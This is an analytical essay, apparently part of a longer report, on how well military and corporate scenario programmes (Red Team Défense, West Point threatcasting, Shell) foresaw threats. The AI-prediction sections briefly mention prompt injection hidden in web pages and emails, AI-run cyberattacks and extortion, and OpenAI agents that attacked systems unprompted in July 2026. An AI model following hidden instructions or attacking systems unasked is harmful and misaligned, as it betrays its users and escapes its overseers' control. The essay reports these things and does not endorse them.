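The organisers also judged likelihood informally. Roussié and colleagues explain that the stories had to be plausible so that officers wouldn't spend their meetings arguing about whether they were. Somebody was therefore rejecting ideas as too unlikely, without recording the limit. When the parliamentary rapporteur asked Chiva whether the team concentrated on the most probable cases, he replied that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds only projects with more than an 80% chance of failing, but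 he didn't describe the Red Team's own approach.

The novelists also relied on familiar examples. They kept reproducing American film plots, and Minvielle ran "detoxification" sessions to break the habit. Contact with the army created the opposite difficulty. "I speak their language now," one author told researchers in April 2022, after two years in the programme.

### What outsiders can check

Very little in the Red Team Défense scenarios can be checked so far. They are set between 2030 and 2060, and the few earlier dates are background, such as the ministry starting to develop NeTAM in 2026. A company base on the Moon in 2034 will be easy to check, but judges could disagree about whether a "balkanisation of reality" has happened. The scenarios also don't include probabilities.

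Secrecy does more lasting damage to the record. Chiva told a conference in April 2021 that all of that year's new topics were classified because "we don't want to expose our vulnerabilities or give ideas to our opponents," Sprenger reported in Defense News. The precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from counting the scenarios, and a future minister could declassify only the ones that come true.

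Chiva told the inquiry that the Covid-19 crisis had resembled one of the Red Team's scenarios, but he did not name the scenario or say when it was written. The team first presented its work in December 2020, when the pandemic was already months old. When the chairman asked whether a pandemic had been among the scenarios, Chiva answered that the Red Team had played no part in the health crisis. He credited an older government document, *Chocs futurs*, which he said had anticipated that kind of crisis rather well.

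The ministry and the organisers also described the work differently. A June 2023 press release from the Ministère des Armées, *Menaces du futur*, says that the Red Team "anticipates" risks that could lead to conflict. Michaud reports Marie Roussié's view that the writers were there to frighten military experts into looking for solutions, since the army already had a foresight service. If that was the aim, the work should be judged by the decisions officers changed because of it rather than by how many of its scenarios came true.

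### What the ministry reported

Chiva promised in 2021 that the agency would evaluate the effects after the third season. That season ended on 29 June 2023 with a presentation at the Banque de France. In its innovation document for that year, the Ministère des Armées declared the exploratory phase over and said that the programme had helped to guide work on innovation and strategic anticipation. The ministry gave no figures and named no threat that the armed forces had spotted sooner or decision they had changed. The most concrete sign of influence in the document is that planners of the 2026 edition of ORION, a large military exercise, were using the Red Team's methods to strain the participating forces.

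A successor, RADAR, followed in October 2024. *Anticipation stratégique* (2024), the announcement from the Ministère des Armées, says the new programme will build on the experience of the Red Team's four seasons but doesn't report what that experience showed. RADAR was open to students, company directors, engineers and people from the arts. They met in Paris on 7 November 2024 to work through "France Fiction 2034", a dystopian crisis set only ten years ahead, and propose remedies, which specialists then reviewed. The shorter horizon should make RADAR easier to check.

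The agency's *Bilan d'activités 2024*, from the Ministère des Armées, describes a RADAR scenario in which a bacterium that digests plastic makes the material disappear. The agency also says that the Red Team's eight scenarios served as a basis for discussion and spread a spirit of innovation among decision-makers, but it published no measurements to support this claim about attitudes.

The closest thing to an independent evaluation is an audit of military foresight between 2017 and 2024 by the Cour des comptes, France's public auditor. Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, a summary of the audit, puts the cost at €5.83 million for the Red Team and €2.61 million for RADAR. The auditors found both useful for making people aware of the improbable, but found their impact hard to measure. They recommended moving money towards research; the ministry's support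 for strategic research came to about €2 million in 2024.

The audit also names developments that surprised the French armed forces despite their foresight work: small armed drones, reusable space launchers, high-intensity war in Ukraine, North Korea's involvement and anti-French feeling in Africa. The Red Team's public scenarios touch on these only loosely. "The Space Rush" depends on cheap access to space, but it appeared in 2023, when reusable rockets were already in regular service. The writers' instructions were to start at 2030, so it would be unfair to judge the scenarios' coverage by these developments. They do show a drawback of starting at 2030, since several of the surprises came while the programme was still running.

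### Sangar's criticism

The strongest public objection to the programme is political. *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (Sangar, 2025) summarises an article written for *Security Dialogue*. Sangar reads the scenario "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold" as a story in which civilian institutions are powerless and the army, as the last source of stability, steps in, dismantles the safe spheres and reunites the nation. Sangar calls this "exceptionalist militarism", in which armed forces justify extra influence by claiming that only they can meet existential threats. The book of the first scenarios became a bestseller, and major French media praised it. In 2021, retired generals published an open letter warning of "civilizational collapse".

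Sangar's political criticism could be entirely right without showing that the scenarios were bad at finding threats, because a story can flatter an army and still describe a real danger. The criticism matters for coverage only if the same bias affected which threats the writers described. There is some sign that it did, since the military side chose the themes and, as Michaud notes, the writers had to press officers for permission to write about space. A ministry also seems unlikely to choose a story in which its own generals seize power.

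Other scenarios fit the criticism less well. In "Barbary Pirates 3.0", the danger comes from a weakness in the ministry's own invention, and in "P-Nation", a government policy of implanting chips in citizens drives some of them to join the enemy. The writers could evidently criticise the ministry up to a point. Outsiders can read only the stories the ministry released, which may be more flattering than the secret ones.

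Sangar also complains that the stories were presented to the public with an air of scientific authority, as if they were evidence-based forecasts. This complaint is more directly relevant to accuracy. Official backing probably makes a vivid story more persuasive. Publishing probabilities, even very low ones, would have helped correct the impression of scientific authority.

### Programmes elsewhere

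Similar work has gone on in the United States, where the think tank SIGMA has connected science fiction writers with government since the 1990s. More recently, the American military's SciTech Futures programme has worked with writers to imagine future conflicts, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has published speculative stories, and NATO has commissioned an anthology. The American authors Peter Singer and August Cole have interested the Pentagon in what they call "fictional intelligence". Frank Sauer, a defence researcher in Munich, told Sprenger that such work is meant to light up "dark corners" of what is possible, and that nobody should confuse it with detailed prediction.

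Neither Sangar nor Michaud cites an evaluation of any of these programmes, and no published evaluation appears to score their stories against later events. Threatcasting, an American workshop method with a ten-year horizon, did produce dated public reports that others can check. The Pentagon's original red teams imagined Soviet tactics during the Cold War, without novelists. Chiva could not say how well they had anticipated events either. When the chairman of the inquiry asked him, he said he supposed the experience had been useful.

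## A 2016 military exercise about the threats of 2026

Like the French writers' programme, threatcasting asks people to imagine unwelcome futures, but its organisers named a year and published their worksheets. In August 2016 the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, brought 25 people together for two days to imagine the digital threats of 2026. The group included army officers, engineers, academics, a member of the New York police and Chris Claremont, who wrote the *X-Men* comics. *A Widening Attack Plain*, the report by the futurist Brian David Johnson, prints the worksheets for all 14 stories they invented, so readers can count the failures as well as the successes.

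### How threatcasting works

Vanatta and Johnson (2018), in *Threatcasting*, describe four phases:

1. **Inputs.** Specialists give talks of 10 to 15 minutes. Participants split into groups of three or four, list the main points and discuss what each could lead to.
2. **Story writing.** Each group rolls dice to pick one point from each talk. It then invents a person in a particular place who suffers the effects of a threat, and goes through the same event from the attacker's side.
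3. **Working back.** The group lists "gates", which are actions that defenders could take, and "flags", which are events outside their control that would show the threat getting closer. It also sets targets for four and eight years ahead.
4. **Synthesis.** The organisers look for patterns across the stories and write a report with recommendations.

Most governments, bosses and current projects will be gone in ten years, so participants feel free to depart from official plans. Ten years is also short enough to keep them from writing pure science fiction. The dice keep them from choosing only the points that suit a future they already have in mind.

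But the organisers choose the talks. In 2016 one of the seven inputs was a talk on supply chains, and every group had to use a point from it. Many of the stories then included attacks on supply chains, but this is weak evidence of how likely the participants thought such attacks were.

### From dice to a dirty bomb

"Here Comes the Hammer" was based on seven points chosen at random, including devices that generate data on their own, the effect of disrupted information on supply chains, and enemies who attack soft targets. Its main character was Michael Charles Hammer, a warehouse manager in Brooklyn, and the worksheet has several jokes about the rapper MC Hammer.

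In the group's version, terrorists learn that a scanner at a port in Brooklyn needs a spare part. They infect smart homes and hospitals with malware that orders huge amounts of baby milk. Automated trucks give the milk priority, so the spare part arrives late and the port has to search containers by hand. A dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, gets through. The group's main gate was a manual override that would let Hammer reroute the trucks. The group's flags included homes that order their own supplies and a point beyond which nobody can go back to manual methods.

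The finished story in the report is set in the autumn of 2025, and the terrorists now have a state sponsor, the fictional Republic of Kraznovia. They pose as reporters to bribe a port worker, spy on the supply chain through a small firm in New Jersey and rent control of millions of hacked refrigerators. The bomb explodes too early, within a mile of the hero's workplace, and kills him and many others near the port.

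*What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (Johnson and Vanatta, 2019) attributes the method's power to such details. They help a planner see where to intervene, but every added step makes the whole plot less likely. The only probability in the story is the terrorists' 90% chance of getting the bomb through manual searches. Suppose that four earlier steps each had a generous 50% chance: the scanners fail, the terrorists find out in time, the refrigerators delay the parts, and the port keeps unloading. The bomb would then get through about 6% of the time.

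### Scoring the stories

Three of the 14 stories can't be scored. One is set at the 2028 Olympics and another in 2050. In the third, the threat is that the police might catch the main character, a criminal hacker in London.

Each of the other 11 stories counts as having come true if attackers anywhere used roughly the same method on the same kind of target and did the same kind of harm between the workshop and late 2026. It counts as having partly come true if the method and target match but the harm was different or much smaller.

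| Story | Imagined attack | Closest later event | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning Off the Lights | Hackers enter a power plant's controls through an engineer's home computer | Hackers cut power to part of Kyiv, December 2016 | Arrived |
| Health Club Fiasco | Believers in ethnic purity steal a gym's DNA records for blackmail | Hackers offered lists of 23andMe customers, sorted by ancestry, for sale in 2023 | Partly |
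| The Heart of the Sea | China falsifies satellite navigation and seizes a Filipino fishing crew | False signals misled ships in the Black Sea in 2017, and elsewhere since | Partly |
| Project Mayhem | False evidence of a wife's infidelity demoralises a soldier abroad | Russian forces texted Ukrainian soldiers' families false news of deaths | Partly |
| Here Comes the Hammer | Fake milk orders help a dirty bomb reach New York | None known | Not arrived |
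| The Robot Pain Train | Sabotaged chips make care robots hurt patients | None known | Not arrived |
| Code Red | A foreign company hacks a rival's insulin pumps, killing patients | Recall of hackable pumps in 2019, with no known deaths | Not arrived |
| Infernal Combustion | Attackers crash self-driving cars across the country | None known | Not arrived |
| DetroitX | A teenager hacks traffic lights and causes train crashes | None known | Not arrived |
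| Rise of the Social Panda | Singapore gives each citizen a single score | None known | Not arrived |
| Building the Future | Hidden suppliers feed poor steel into an automated global market | None known | Not arrived |

One of the 11 stories clearly came true, a precision of 9%, or 36% if the three partial matches count. It was also the easiest to predict, because it was a recent attack moved to Chicago. In December 2015, hackers had blacked out part of Ukraine after tricking power company staff with infected emails.

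Other reasonable rules give very different results. A judge who requires the attack to happen in the country where the story is set, with the same harm, would find no hits. A more lenient judge could give partial credit for pieces of a story. In October 2016, two months after the workshop, attackers used hacked cameras and video recorders to knock Twitter and Netflix offline for much of a day. In June 2017, malware spread through a small Ukrainian software firm and halted port terminals around the world, including one in the Port of New York and New Jersey. Both kinds of attack are important parts of the Hammer story, although the real attacks didn't involve the story's milk or bomb. The same judge might match the sabotaged robots with the explosive-filled pagers that Israel used against Hezbollah members in September 2024. The total would then be six of 11, or 55%.

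The participants had heard an argument for tolerating false alarms from Steven Neuberg, a psychologist who gave one of the talks. He compared human threat detection to a smoke detector, which makers set to go off too often because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. The argument works when the precaution is cheap, like the manual override for Hammer's trucks. It is much weaker for the power plant group's proposal to build a separate network for the country's 3,200 plants.

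### General claims and flags

Many of the report's broader claims, unlike its stories, are too vague to be proved wrong. For example, one of its two main threats, "Efficiency is easy to hack", means that attackers can exploit any system if they know what it was designed to maximise. Almost any successful attack on an automated business would fit that description.

By contrast, a cyber forecasting exercise described by Lawfare, a publication on national security law, included the question of whether the United States would claim that Russian disinformation had tried to influence the 2022 midterm elections. The answer was yes. The claim in Johnson that attackers will target individuals online "as a means of influence and destabilization" describes much the same danger, but comes with no test that could show it to be wrong.

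The 24 flags in the main report are easier to check, and several have occurred. There was a global recession in 2020, American regulators reversed their net neutrality rules in 2017, and the United States left one of the two trade agreements on the list and replaced the other. Other flags have not occurred, such as the European Union abolishing its privacy laws. A stricter EU privacy law took effect in 2018.

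Some of the hits deserve little credit. A recession within ten years was fairly likely anyway. The report came out in February 2017, according to the Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017), and its flag about an election hack cites a news article from 30 December 2016, four months after the workshop. Some of the report's evidence therefore appeared after the predictions it supports.

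### What the participants expected of AI

In the main report, AI is mostly a weapon that people use or a machine that they fool. Its most specific prediction is that criminals and states will use AI to watch for weaknesses and exploit them, even weaknesses created by an unrelated protester. The first part of this prediction has come true. In 2025, state-backed hackers used an AI agent to do most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. There is no well-known case of AI exploiting a weakness that an unrelated protester created.

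Johnson also warned that automated systems would act on data that nobody could validate, and gave the example of a false tweet from a hacked Associated Press account in 2013, which briefly wiped $136 billion off the American stock market. Attackers now exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions in web pages and emails for AI assistants to read and follow. The report describes the weakness but not this way of exploiting it, so "partly arrived" is a fair score.

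The best AI prediction in the exercise did not appear in the main text. One group wrote on its worksheet that machines would "routinely be able to pass the Turing Test", meaning that people couldn't tell them from humans in conversation, and that society would need ways to check whether a person had written a given text. In a 2025 text-chat experiment, people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a character, as the human more often than they picked the real one. The organisers left the group's prediction out of their synthesis but included "efficiency is easy to hack".

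The worksheets also contain a serious forecasting error. Notes from the final discussion attribute the challenge of the next ten years to "dumb AI or functional AI", built for specific tasks. By 2026, the most important systems were general-purpose models that write, program and carry out long tasks. Participants who expected narrow tools had little reason to consider the dangers of such models.

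### Threats missing from the report

To estimate coverage, one can start from eight prominent AI and cyber threats of 2024 to 2026:

- ransomware that disrupts health care nationwide, as in the attack on the American payments firm Change Healthcare in February 2024
- fraud with faked video, such as the call that led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to pay out about $25 million in 2024
- huge thefts of cryptocurrency, including $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from the exchange Bybit in 2025
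- mass outages with no manual fallback, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in July 2024
- hidden instructions that hijack AI assistants
- cyberattacks run largely by AI
- AI agents that attack systems without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did in July 2026
- chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm

The participants described three of the eight (38%) at least loosely. They foresaw hijacked data and AI-run attacks in general terms. They also worried about outages, because Delta's computers had failed that month and the airline could no longer use paper tickets as a backup. Delta was among the airlines hit hardest by outages in 2024.

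They missed the other five. The word "ransomware" appears once, in a worksheet's list of things to guard against, and no character in the stories loses money to a faked face or voice. People who know the outcomes chose this list of eight, and a different selection would change the percentage.

The most interesting omission is AI that acts on its own, because the participants came close to imagining it. In "The Robot Pain Train", care robots start hurting their patients because a human group has sabotaged their chips. The group posts boasts online in the robots' name, and the public assumes that the robots have turned malicious. The participants thought of machines that harm people of their own accord, but only as a mistaken belief the public would hold.

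### The 2017 workshop on weaponised AI

The organisers returned to AI in May 2017 at Arizona State University, where 47 participants wrote 22 stories about 2027. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta et al., 2017) draws three main threats from these stories. 2027 is still a year away, so any score is provisional.

**Surveillance and coercion.** AI would gather scattered information about people, find their weak points and help criminals blackmail them. In one story, a stranger on a train shows a Goldman Sachs programmer a compromising video and demands that she tamper with the bank's trading software. This has partly happened. In 2025 a criminal used Anthropic's AI model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, work out how much to demand and write the ransom notes. The victims were mostly institutions rather than individuals with secrets.

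**The AI weapons factory.** In the story behind this threat, American researchers build an AI to manage energy, and their foreign hosts use it for war. Johnson and colleagues argued that such a factory could be anywhere and would be nearly impossible to identify from outside, because software needs few raw materials. That is true of small programs and copied models, but developers train the most capable systems in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide.

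**Careless destabilisation** covers job losses, a public backlash and a loss of trust in AI, with no threshold for any of them, so it is too broad to score.

In one of the talks, the writer Sam Harris asked whether people could develop AI without losing control of it. But this synthesis, too, is mainly about people misusing AI. Two of its stories are closer to an AI failing by itself. In one, medical AI in Nigeria can't save babies with sickle cell disease because of an unnoticed flaw. In the other, a doctor in Taiwan catches her AI recommending the wrong drug, and the story ends with the question of who was behind it.

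### How the organisers judge their own work

No published evaluation appears to score either workshop against later events. In the book chapter *Threatcasting in a Military Setting*, Vanatta and Johnson (2020) acknowledge that the method's results "cannot be mathematically validated" for now. Their main evidence of success is that people used the results. The technology company Cisco adapted the New York story for an event on supply chains, and five business ideas from the event received funding. This shows that the story had some value to executives, but not that it predicted a real threat, because they would have found it just as useful if the threat were imaginary.

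In their earlier technical note, Vanatta and Johnson go further and suggest that threatcasting, applied in 1935, could have come closer than most methods to predicting Hiroshima. Nobody can test this, and H. G. Wells had already published a novel about atomic bombs in 1914.

The note also proposes checking whether the nearest flag occurred on time and whether an action by defenders disrupted the threat. The first is a good test, but the 2016 report doesn't date its flags. The second implies that the method can count as successful even when a threat never arrives, if somebody acted on the warning and the action worked.

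### When a warning prevents the threat

This is a reasonable standard for people whose job is to stop attacks. If an officer reads the Hammer story, fixes the port's scanners and so prevents an attack on Brooklyn, the officer has used the story well, even though it would count as a false alarm in the table above.

The participants could defend any false alarm by saying that their warning may have prevented the threat, so they could claim credit whether or not it arrived. To earn credit for prevention, they would need to show that the attack was reasonably likely without the warning, that somebody acted because of the warning, and that this action prevented the attack.

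The absence of an attack is very weak evidence of any of this, because such attacks are rare even without a warning. Suppose a dirty bomb had a 5% chance of hitting New York within ten years, and a successful warning would halve that to 2.5%. The chance of ten years without an attack would then be 95% if the warning failed and 97.5% if it worked. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the warning had worked should raise that only to 50.6% after ten years without an attack.

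"Code Red" shows how hard it is to tell whether a story helped prevent an attack. American regulators announced a recall of hackable insulin pumps in 2019, and nobody is known to have died from such an attack. But a security researcher had publicly hacked his own pump in 2011, so regulators could have known about the danger without the story from West Point.

It is easier to check whether defenders took the recommended actions than what those actions prevented. One of the report's targets for 2020 was to promote an encryption standard for household devices connected to the internet. In December 2020 the United States passed a law requiring security standards for such devices, but only for those that federal agencies buy. Senators had introduced the first version in 2017, after the attack that took Twitter and Netflix offline, which gave them a reason to act that didn't depend on the West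 Point meeting.

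## Scenario planning in companies, from Herman Kahn to Shell

Companies took scenario writing from American nuclear strategists. Herman Kahn worked at RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in the 1950s and became notorious for arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, which sold RAND's methods to corporations. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, names the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell as an early client. Shell's planners later wrote the most famous scenarios in business, which many people credit with foreseeing the 1973 oil crisis.

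### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. Most of the book consists of scenarios, which they didn't present as predictions. They warned that a "surprise-free" future, in which current trends continue, could be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have a chance of less than 1%. The book's list of 100 "very likely" innovations, on which Rantanen counted only about 20 successes, is much easier to score than the scenarios.

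For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, about 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better and so counted as accurate. That is more than double Rantanen's count.

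About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but no more than half were right in any of the other eight fields. The panel gave some of its lowest marks to the forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Albright attributes the success in computing to falling costs, which let more people experiment and so kept the trend going. Forecasters could extend that trend, but they have no similar trend to work from when the threat is novel.

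Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that many items to come true. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.90, much worse than the 0.5 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser admits that the book's wording is ambiguous and that there is no 1967 poll of other experts for comparison. The score covers only the list of innovations, so it doesn't measure how useful the book's scenarios were or how well Kahn could spot dangers.

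### Wack's method

Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, met Kahn in 1965 and joined the planning group at Shell's London headquarters in 1971. At the time, Shell used a planning system that projected its business six years ahead. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack argued that forecasts are often right because the world often doesn't change much, and that they fail when managers most need them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five leading forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

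Wack stopped looking for better forecasts and wrote scenarios instead. The business method that grew out of this work has four steps:

1. Planners pick the forces outside the company's control that matter most to its decisions. For Shell in France, these were the supply of natural gas, which was the only fuel that could compete with oil, and government rules that favoured French oil companies.
2. They separate what is settled from what is uncertain. Wack's example of something settled was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which means floods at the foot of the Himalayas within two days and at Benares about a week later.
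3. They write two to four contrasting stories. In France, plentiful or scarce gas, combined with old or liberalised rules, gave four.
4. They test a strategy against each story, asking what the company would do if it came true and what that means for decisions today.

Wack found that the second step mattered most. The French stories merely combined two obvious uncertainties, and managers could do little with them.

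For the fourth step, Wack's team sometimes asked how much Shell would regret a plan that turned out to be wrong. Suppose a new refinery would earn $100 million if demand keeps growing and lose $200 million if there is an oil shock. The worst regret is $200 million if the company builds it and $100 million if it doesn't, so a company that wants to limit its worst regret won't build. But the refinery makes money on average if the chance of a shock is below one in three, so managers who want to know how much their caution costs them still need a rough probability.

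### What Shell's planners expected

Shell's first attempts were poor. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, describes an internal study from January 1971. Its writers apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Later in 1971, Wack's team wrote four scenarios, including one in which the producing countries tripled their tax on oil, but Shell's top managers saw nothing in them to act on.

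Shell's team did much better once it asked what each producing country wanted. Demand for imported oil was rising quickly and spare capacity was running out. Saudi Arabia earned more than it could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran would soon be pumping oil faster than companies found more, so it would want higher prices. Wack pointed out that Iran could reach this conclusion without being hostile to the West, and that Shell would have done the same in its place.

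In September 1972 the team showed top managers six scenarios in two groups. In the three "A" scenarios, supply was disrupted and prices rose steeply in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate an agreement made in Tehran. The team included the three "B" scenarios, in which there was no disruption, mainly to show how much would have to go right to avoid one.

One of the B scenarios, "three miracles", required companies to find enough new oil in every region, producers to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough, so with five independent regions, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A rough probability estimate therefore helped persuade managers of a story, even though Wack wanted scenarios to replace forecasts.

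The shock came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and Arab states cut oil production. Shell's planners had identified the threat and thought it more likely than the alternatives. They were wrong about the date by two years, and more wrong about the size of the price rise. The highest price in their January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, but by January 1974 the official price of Gulf oil was $11.65. Jefferson recalls telling Shell's chairman, before he joined the company, to expect $10 to $12, though he published this half a century later.

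It is also debatable whether Shell's planners were right about the cause of the price rise. Madureira, in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (Bösch and Graf, 2014), describes a dispute over whether the war or the tight oil market did more to raise prices. Wack's reasoning was nearly all correct if the market mattered more. If the war did, the planners foresaw a similar outcome for a different reason, although they did warn that a system without spare capacity could not cope with a war.

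Many experts did worse than Shell. In the early 1970s, official and corporate planners could reasonably expect oil to cost $3 to $4.50 a barrel in 1985. After the decade's two oil shocks, it averaged about $10 (all prices in 1971 dollars). But others also expected trouble. Madureira gives equal credit to James Akins, an American diplomat. A BP study predicted limits on supply, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), and Turnbull notes that other oil companies were warning governments too. The threat was also not entirely novel, since Arab states had tried an oil embargo in 1967 and failed.

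### What managers did about it

Wack estimated that before the oil shock, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. The team tried again in 1973 with stories closer to managers' own worries. It told exploration staff that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that their industry would soon grow slowly. Wack admitted that it still took the events of October to convince the remaining doubters.

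Wack's main example of a change is that Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, which he thought helped them adjust faster. According to the introduction to his article, Shell also sold its surplus oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while competitors were stockpiling. Neither claim comes with a comparison showing what Shell would have done without scenarios.

The investment that Jefferson traces most directly to the early scenarios failed. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the energy market. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had designed a new type of reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back Shell's share.

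Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, questions whether they led directly to better strategy or profits, and quotes two former insiders who called the evidence for a link to strategy "circumstantial, at best". Turnbull replies that Wack's own papers show that his work influenced the company, and that British government archives suggest it also influenced Edward Heath's government. Both could be right, because a scenario can change what people do without increasing profits. Shell also had its own reasons for spreading the warning, since it hoped that if consumers saved oil, governments would be less likely to nationalise the industry.

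### Shell's less famous scenarios

Jefferson went through Shell's scenario books in order, so his history includes many expectations that admirers rarely mention. This table lists some of them alongside the January 1971 study and the 1972 scenarios.

| Date | What Shell's planners expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Oil at $2.75 a barrel or less by 1975 | More than $10 |
| September 1972 | A supply disruption in 1975, in three scenarios of six | A disruption in October 1973 |
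| January 1973 | Oil at $6.15 a barrel in the highest scenario | $11.65 by January 1974 |
| October 1974 | Either a troubled world of slow growth or a "New Belle Epoque" | Slower growth in most industrial countries |
| January 1976 | Nuclear power near half of all electricity by 1990, or a "nuclear disappointment" | Less than a quarter, even in industrial countries |
| January 1977 | Solar panels get much cheaper but have no major impact before the early 21st century | Correct |

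Anyone who writes two opposite stories has a good chance of getting one of them right, so the entries for 1974 and 1976 deserve little credit as predictions. Which story the planners believed matters more. Wack took the New Belle Epoque seriously, while most of his colleagues thought the gloomier story more realistic. The 1977 judgment on solar power, which was much more like a forecast than a story, was arguably more impressive than the famous one on oil, because it was right about both the direction and the rough timing decades ahead.

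The largest omission is climate change. Andersson found almost nothing in the scenario archives about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concluded that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. They thought about environmentalists mostly as people who might obstruct drilling. The chemist James Lovelock had raised this kind of problem in a 1966 scenario for Shell, in which people needed more and more energy to fight the effects of pollution from energy use. But for the next two decades, Shell's planners concentrated on threats to the supply and sale of oil.

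### Why people cite Shell

The 1973 story is easy to tell because it has a date and a sudden price rise that readers can check, and a hero, Wack, who had studied with a Hindu teacher in India. Fosbrook traces how publishers and consultants turned it into a legend. The journalist Art Kleiner wrote an admiring article about Wack in 1989, then ghostwrote books by two other Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. Readers who found the same story in the article and the books could easily have taken them for independent accounts. Two earlier articles by Shell staff, from 1979 and 1980, discuss the scenarios without mentioning Wack.

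Schwartz and another Shell planner also had a financial interest in the story, because they helped to found Global Business Network, a consultancy that sold scenario planning to other companies. The list of claimed successes also grew. Kleiner wrote in strategy+business that scenarios had alerted Shell's directors to the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. A textbook, *Scenario Planning in Organizations*, adds Hurricane Katrina and the attacks of September 11, 2001 to the successes claimed for scenario planning in general. Such lists don't count failures, so their examples may have been selected in hindsight.

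Other companies that used scenarios had less success. General Electric was experimenting with them in 1967, before Shell's became famous, and Fosbrook notes that it lost market share steeply in the 1980s. Global Business Network failed to foresee the collapse of the technology bubble in 2000, although it had profited heavily from the boom. None of these cases, including Shell's, proves that scenarios work or that they are useless.

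Many practitioners would not judge scenarios by their accuracy. Two former Shell staff, Wilkinson and Kupers, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the company's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". A planning method can reasonably have other aims, but then the relevant evidence is whether it improves the way managers think and decide, not whether it anticipated the 1973 crisis.

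### Effects on managers and firms

Researchers have tested this with students, professionals and whole companies. None of the four studies below measured whether people detected real threats.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, ran experiments in which MBA students gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Working with scenarios made their ranges wider. This is probably an improvement, because people usually make such ranges too narrow. Someone who was sure in 1971 that oil would cost $2 to $3 in 1975 would have done better with $2 to $12. But a range of $0 to $1,000 would have been even safer, yet useless, so wider ranges alone don't show better judgment.

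Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, compared scenario planning with conventional strategy tools in an experiment with graduate management students. They measured framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options as losses instead of gains. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved the quality of decisions. Less framing bias should help managers respond sensibly to a danger they already know about, but it wouldn't necessarily help them find a new one.

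Professionals may react differently from students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) compared experts' judgments of transport infrastructure investments before and after they used scenarios. The scenarios did not consistently make the experts less confident. Experts tended to favour an investment more after reading a scenario in which it would be useful, and less after one in which it would not. Those who used several scenarios moved towards more flexible options.

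Flexibility is valuable against threats that nobody has identified. The experts' response to single scenarios is more worrying, because it lets whoever chooses the scenarios sway an investment decision. Shell's reactor purchase may be an example, since it followed a scenario in which nuclear power did well.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance*, compared the foresight practices of about 80 large companies, mostly European, in 2008 with how much foresight each business needed. By 2015 the best-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than the average, and their growth in market value was 200% higher. However, foresight may not have caused the profits, because well-run companies may be both more profitable and more likely to pay for foresight. The measure also covered much more than scenarios, such as scanning for new trends. And companies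 can profit from spotting opportunities too, so we can't tell from these figures whether any of them saw a threat coming sooner than its rivals.

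## Intelligence warnings, crisis exercises and AI role-play

Companies can keep their old scenarios private, but after a disaster a public inquiry can often find out what officials had imagined beforehand. The 9/11 Commission examined this in *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its report on the al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001. It blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. *Institutionalizing Imagination* (2015), an essay on the report, quotes the Commission's judgment that the "most important failure" was of imagination.

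The Commission's own evidence makes that verdict look too simple, because quite a few people had described terrorists using aircraft as weapons.

### Who had imagined the attack

| Date | Who | What they described | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Tom Clancy, in the novel *Debt of Honor* | A pilot crashes an airliner into the Capitol | Clancy's novels helped alert a White House official |
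| 1995 | Abdul Hakim Murad, a captured bomb plotter | Flying a plane into CIA headquarters | He told the Philippine authorities |
| 1998 | Two intelligence reports | Libyans crash a plane into the World Trade Center; an aircraft full of explosives hits an American city | Nobody could corroborate either |
| 1998 | Richard Clarke, White House counterterrorism coordinator | Terrorists fly a Learjet full of explosives towards Washington | An exercise that ended without a clear solution |
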